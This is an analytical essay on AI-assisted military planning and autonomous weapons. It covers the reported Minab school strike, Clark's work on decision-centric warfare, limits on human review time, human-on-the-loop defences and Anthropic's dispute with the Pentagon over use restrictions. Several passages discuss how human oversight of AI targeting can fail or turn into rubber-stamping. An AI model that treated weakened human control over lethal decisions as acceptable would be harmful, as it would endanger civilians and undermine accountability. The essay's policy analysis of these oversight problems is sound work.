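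One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. In November 2026, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

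The public evidence therefore does not show whether AI proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or only passed along old information. It also does not show what the person who approved the strike saw, or how long they had to look at it. It remains possible but unproven that someone at Minab pressed the "I believe" button. Clark's warning on the podcast about killing civilians concerned AI planning in general, and he did not mention the strike.

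If outdated intelligence was the main cause, better explanations of the plan might not have helped. A commander could have understood the aircraft, the weapon and the route without knowing that the information about the building was old. The software would have had to show the age of that information, and someone would have needed the time and authority to stop and ask for newer intelligence.

Witnesses raised similar worries on September 16, 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that they said AI can shape the decisions leading to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for it. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance.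 She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the AI's recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a bad recommendation soon enough to prevent harm.

A headquarters could partly test whether its officers can check machine-made plans by planting flawed ones in exercises and counting how many the officers catch. It could also record how long they spend on each plan before approving it. Clark and his co-authors recorded planning times in 2020, but they treated short times as an advantage of the software.

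## Autonomy in weapons and the pace of human oversight

A commander who approves a plan also accepts whatever the weapons in it will do without further instructions. On ChinaTalk in March 2026, Clark said it was important to distinguish autonomous weapons from AI used for planning and command. In his view, the two differ in what they can do, the safeguards available, and how much control people are willing to delegate to them.

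A weapon usually has a fairly narrow job, so its developers can test it for that job. Horowitz said on the same podcast that no one would put Claude, which is trained on text from the internet, into a weapon and hope it hit the right target. The Pentagon would use a specialized algorithm trained on specialized data, probably not a language model. Probasco added that the military puts other limits on imperfect weapons, such as who may operate them, when to switch them on and which way to point them. Planning software is harder to restrict like this, because it can propose far more combinations of units than anyone could test beforehand.

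CSIS rejects such a sharp separation and wants the rules on weapons to cover some command software too. Clark's plans for the Navy make that view more plausible. In Seapower's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* (2026), he proposes moving complexity out of individual ships and into the kill chains between them, the sequences of sensing, deciding and acting that lead to a strike. The software that assembles those chains would then do much of what a ship's crew and built-in combat system do now.

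The plan also affects how safe a weapon is. Suppose an armed drone boat recognizes 95 percent of enemy missile boats and mistakes 2 percent of fishing boats for them. If the plan sends it into water with 4 missile boats and 10 fishing boats, it will on average pick out 3.8 missile boats and 0.2 fishing boats, so about 1 in 20 of its targets will be wrong. If the plan sends the same boat through a fishing ground with 4 missile boats and 200 fishing boats, it will on average pick out 4 fishing boats, and slightly more than half of its targets will be wrong. Clark's warning that unsafe planning cancels out a safer weapon seems right, but it is also a reason to judge the weapon and the plan together.

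### What the units do alone

In their 2020 study, Clark and colleagues define autonomy as the delegation of a specified part of decision-making to a person, a machine or a combination of the two. They call it a relationship, not a property of a machine. By that definition, a lieutenant acting under mission command has autonomy, and so does a drone that picks its own route.

In their scheme, the commander delegates the execution of an approved task. Unmanned units might use machine learning to recognize targets or avoid threats, though the authors think such units could take orders, send occasional updates and carry out tasks without any AI. Recognizing a target is different from having permission to attack it, and their description of the process doesn't make clear when a unit would have to ask before attacking.

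The authors cite a Google patent as a precedent for cut-off units predicting each other's movements. The patent describes a self-driving car that adjusts to the predicted behavior of other vehicles. But a car can usually detect the vehicles around it, and roads limit where they can go. A boat moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 5 nautical miles of its last known position after ten minutes without contact, and anywhere within 10 after twenty. Doubling the time quadruples the area in which the boat might be. Knowing the boat's plan narrows that area, unless the boat has had to abandon it.

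Units could also change roles during an operation. A small drone might start as a decoy and become a sensor or a communications relay. The authors suggest that commanders may approve plans faster because they can still alter them afterward. That is reasonable while the radios work, but under jamming, a commander who approved a plan hastily might have no way to correct it.

The same problem makes it less reliable to have units report back when conditions set in advance are met. In the earlier example, the lieutenant asked to be told if an enemy submarine appeared, but a drone boat that had lost contact could detect one and fail to get the message through. The boat needs instructions to stop, as well as report, if it detects anything that would make the attack unacceptable.

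### The cost of waiting for a person

Clark and his co-authors accept that while a commander chooses units and reviews plans, some of those units may move out of position, lose communications or be destroyed. A drone boat doing 40 knots, for example, covers two nautical miles in three minutes. Rejecting a plan and rerunning the software takes more time, and the authors concede that this could cancel some of the speed they hope to gain. They still expect the delay to be much shorter than in traditional planning, and think the confusion their approach causes the enemy could outweigh the delay.

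The time needed for review also limits the size of an operation. If checking each task takes two minutes and a new plan is needed every half hour, one commander can check at most 15 tasks in each plan, with no time left for anything else. The commander could give up some oversight to gain speed by checking less carefully, or maintain oversight by taking on fewer tasks or sharing them with another officer.

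The 2020 wargames provide little evidence that a few extra minutes would lose a battle. Each turn represented two to six hours of fighting. The authors say the games, which used a scripted enemy, did not determine whether the small units' complexity made enemy decisions worse. They recommended further games with live opponents, including some with their own version of Mosaic Warfare.

Some of the benefit of delegation also appeared without planning software, but players still needed help with planning when things went badly. In the third game, returning players on the traditional team used mission command to let subordinate crewed units handle more of the detail, and the gap between the two teams in the number of simultaneous actions narrowed. Once the traditional team began taking losses, it had to think about tactics again, and its fifth turn took so long to plan that it had no time for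 a sixth.

How much time a person can take to decide depends heavily on the mission. Hudson Institute's *Pentagon Needs to Go Faster and Slower on Unmanned Systems* argues for keeping a human in the loop in anti-submarine warfare. Tracking a submarine can take hours or days, and even a sudden engagement takes minutes, not seconds. An attack can also succeed without hitting anything if it worries the submarine's captain enough to leave. Unmanned aircraft and fixed sensors can keep watch for long periods while a person decides how to respond.

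If 40 drones arrive within two minutes and a person needs ten seconds to approve each shot, that person can approve only 12. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline* argues that requiring approval for every intercept in such a mass attack can cause more civilian and military casualties than letting a supervised system fire under rules set beforehand. Its example is Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a human approving each intercept. Much of the moral difficulty is removed because the targets are unmanned, but debris can still kill people, and the system could mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone.

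A person can still decide when to turn such a defense on, where it may fire and when to shut it down. This is human-on-the-loop control, and US policy already treats it more leniently for several kinds of defense. The case for it is strong when the attack is fast and the targets are easy to identify, but much weaker for a weapon searching a fishing ground for boats, where waiting may only mean the target gets away.

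### Adapting between fights

Clark's recent work emphasizes how quickly a force adapts over repeated engagements. In *The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson report from March 2026, Clark, Crone and Patt argue that a force that adapts faster can decisively defeat one with better equipment and more firepower. In *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, an episode of the podcast From the Crow's Nest about the report, Clark said that no wonder weapon was going to get the United States out of its current competition. JED (2026), a magazine on electronic warfare, quotes him attributing Ukraine's resistance to its ability to adapt faster than Russia.

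The 2020 study had made a similar point with examples from the Second World War. As Allied bombers fought German air defenses, and submarines fought the forces hunting them, each side kept introducing new radars, jammers and detectors, and each innovation stayed useful for less time than the one before.

Clark said on ChinaTalk that US forces, after fighting off cheap Iranian-designed Shahed drones, had stopped using expensive SM-2 interceptor missiles against them and switched to guns, jammers and other drones. People can make that sort of change between attacks, even if a machine has to aim and fire during them. The need to adapt quickly is therefore not in itself a reason to take people out of individual decisions to attack. It may be a reason to keep them involved, since somebody has to notice that the enemy has changed tactics. But frequent changes make testing harder, because if developers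 alter a weapon's software every week, last month's test results may be a poor guide to how it behaves now.

Clark also wants more operations that use only unmanned vehicles. Fabey, in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force*, quotes him saying that pairing them with crewed ships and aircraft fails "to exploit the advantages of each." A remote operator can still approve every shot an unmanned vessel takes. But if no crewed ship is nearby, the operator depends on a longer radio link, and if that link is jammed, the vessel must act alone or give up the attack.

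### Enemies with fewer restrictions

A common argument for giving machines more freedom is that the enemy will do it anyway. Hudson Institute's *Fully Exploiting Autonomous Military Systems*, the text for a March 2025 event, says the Pentagon has been slow to take operators out of the loop partly because of "legitimate concerns" about reliability. It adds that China or Russia may not share these concerns and will probably deploy fully autonomous systems in future confrontations.

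Clark moderated the event, but the text is unsigned and attributes no statements to him. Dan Javorsek, president of the company EpiSci, said the Chinese Communist Party may not have the West's legal, moral and ethical reservations. Wahid Nawabi, who runs the drone maker AeroVironment, said the obstacle was policy, not technology. Companies like theirs would probably benefit from looser rules. Clark's remarks on ChinaTalk a year later were more cautious and focused on people executing plans they had not verified.

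The argument confuses scruples with reliability. A government that does not mind killing civilians may gain time by letting its weapons attack on weak evidence, but unreliable weapons can still fail whether or not the government cares about the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that corrupted data, deceptive inputs and electronic warfare can turn an opponent's reliance on autonomy into a weakness. Supporters of decision-centric warfare should welcome this point, since they already want to confuse the enemy's decisions.

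An enemy's autonomous weapons may force the United States to automate some of its defenses, though a ship's crew has little time to stop a missile whether or not a person chose to launch it. That doesn't mean American weapons need the same freedom to attack. The 2020 study also warns that enemy leaders might see a complex and uncertain American deployment as preparation for an attack, or as weakness, and strike first. If both sides had fast autonomous forces, their leaders would have even less time to discover such a mistake.

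Autonomous weapons could also be hard to stop. Clark explained on ChinaTalk that Iran's Revolutionary Guards could keep launching missiles after losing senior leaders because their units had trained to operate without contacting headquarters. He saw no easy way for the war to end cleanly. The people in those units might at least hear of a ceasefire on the radio, but a government that sends out autonomous weapons needs a way to call them back or a time limit after which they stop attacking.

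### Approval that comes too late

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that in realistic conditions, automation bias, short decision times and the mismatch between human and machine speed turn supervision by a human on the loop into rubber-stamping. INSS's *Losing the Loop* claims more narrowly that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. AI removes many of the delays that used to force people to pause and reflect. Yet Annett's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* points out that a faster pace does not reduce the accountability of the humans in command. Officers could have to answer for attacks that they had the authority to stop but didn't understand in time.

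Annett and Giordano, both researchers at the National Defense University, consider approval at the moment of a strike too late and would build the commander's intent into the software beforehand. They oppose adding approvals for earlier steps, such as positioning forces or ranking targets, because asking a person about every one would lose the speed that makes the AI useful. Their model, set out in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), treats an AI agent's activity as a mix of components that change at different rates, written A(f), where f is frequency. The slow components include the commander's intent and policy limits, and the fast ones are reactions to local events.

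A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each component of A(f) according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions. The result is the agent's actual behavior, S(f). If the weighting works by multiplication, S(f) = W(f) × A(f). Suppose a drone boat's tendency to chase sudden radar contacts has a strength of 0.8. A weight of 0.25 near fishing boats would cut it to 0.2, while a weight of 1 would leave the boat's tendency to stay near the tanker unchanged.

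Annett and Giordano's model is still more of a sketch than a design. They use S(f) for the agent's behavior in their text but for supervisory constraints in a figure caption. They also want to represent authority as a matter of degree, but some orders are absolute. A low weight would only make an attack on a hospital less likely, and the law requires a commander to rule out an unlawful one. The model includes "structured constraints," which might do this, but they don't explain how a flat prohibition would fit into a spectrum of fast and slow behavior.

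Clark's emphasis on planning answers Annett and Giordano's objection about timing fairly well, and it leaves the choice of tasks and acceptable risk with someone who knows the current situation. Annett and Giordano would shift authority toward designing and calibrating the system, so an engineer might make important choices months before the fight. But their limits would keep working after the radio fails. The two approaches could be combined. For example, the lieutenant who barred vessels from going within 12 miles of the coast could program the boats not to cross that line.

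Neither approach ensures that the commander understands the plan. Clark's "I believe" button describes a failure at the planning stage, so moving human judgment earlier does not help if the commander is already overwhelmed at that stage. Giving each commander fewer tasks would help more, but would be somewhat slower.

### Who may restrict future uses

An AI supplier may also want to limit how the military uses its product. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain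 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August.

Clark discussed the dispute in early March, before these rulings, and agreed with Horowitz that it was not about anything the government had proposed to do. Clark thought Anthropic objected to new terms so open-ended that they amounted to no terms of service, and wanted to keep the ability to stop future uses it disagreed with. Horowitz compared the government's attitude to its dealings with Lockheed, which does not choose the targets for the missiles it sells. He said Anthropic saw itself as providing a service in which its own staff would help build each use.

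Clark asked whether the military was using Claude through Anthropic's servers or had received its own copy. He suspected that Anthropic's staff were still involved day to day, but neither he nor Probasco knew. The answer matters because a company can refuse requests to a service it runs, but may have only a contract to rely on once it has handed over a copy.

Even an enforceable contract would have to define "autonomous weapon," which Probasco said is very hard to do. A narrow definition could leave out the planning software Clark warned about.
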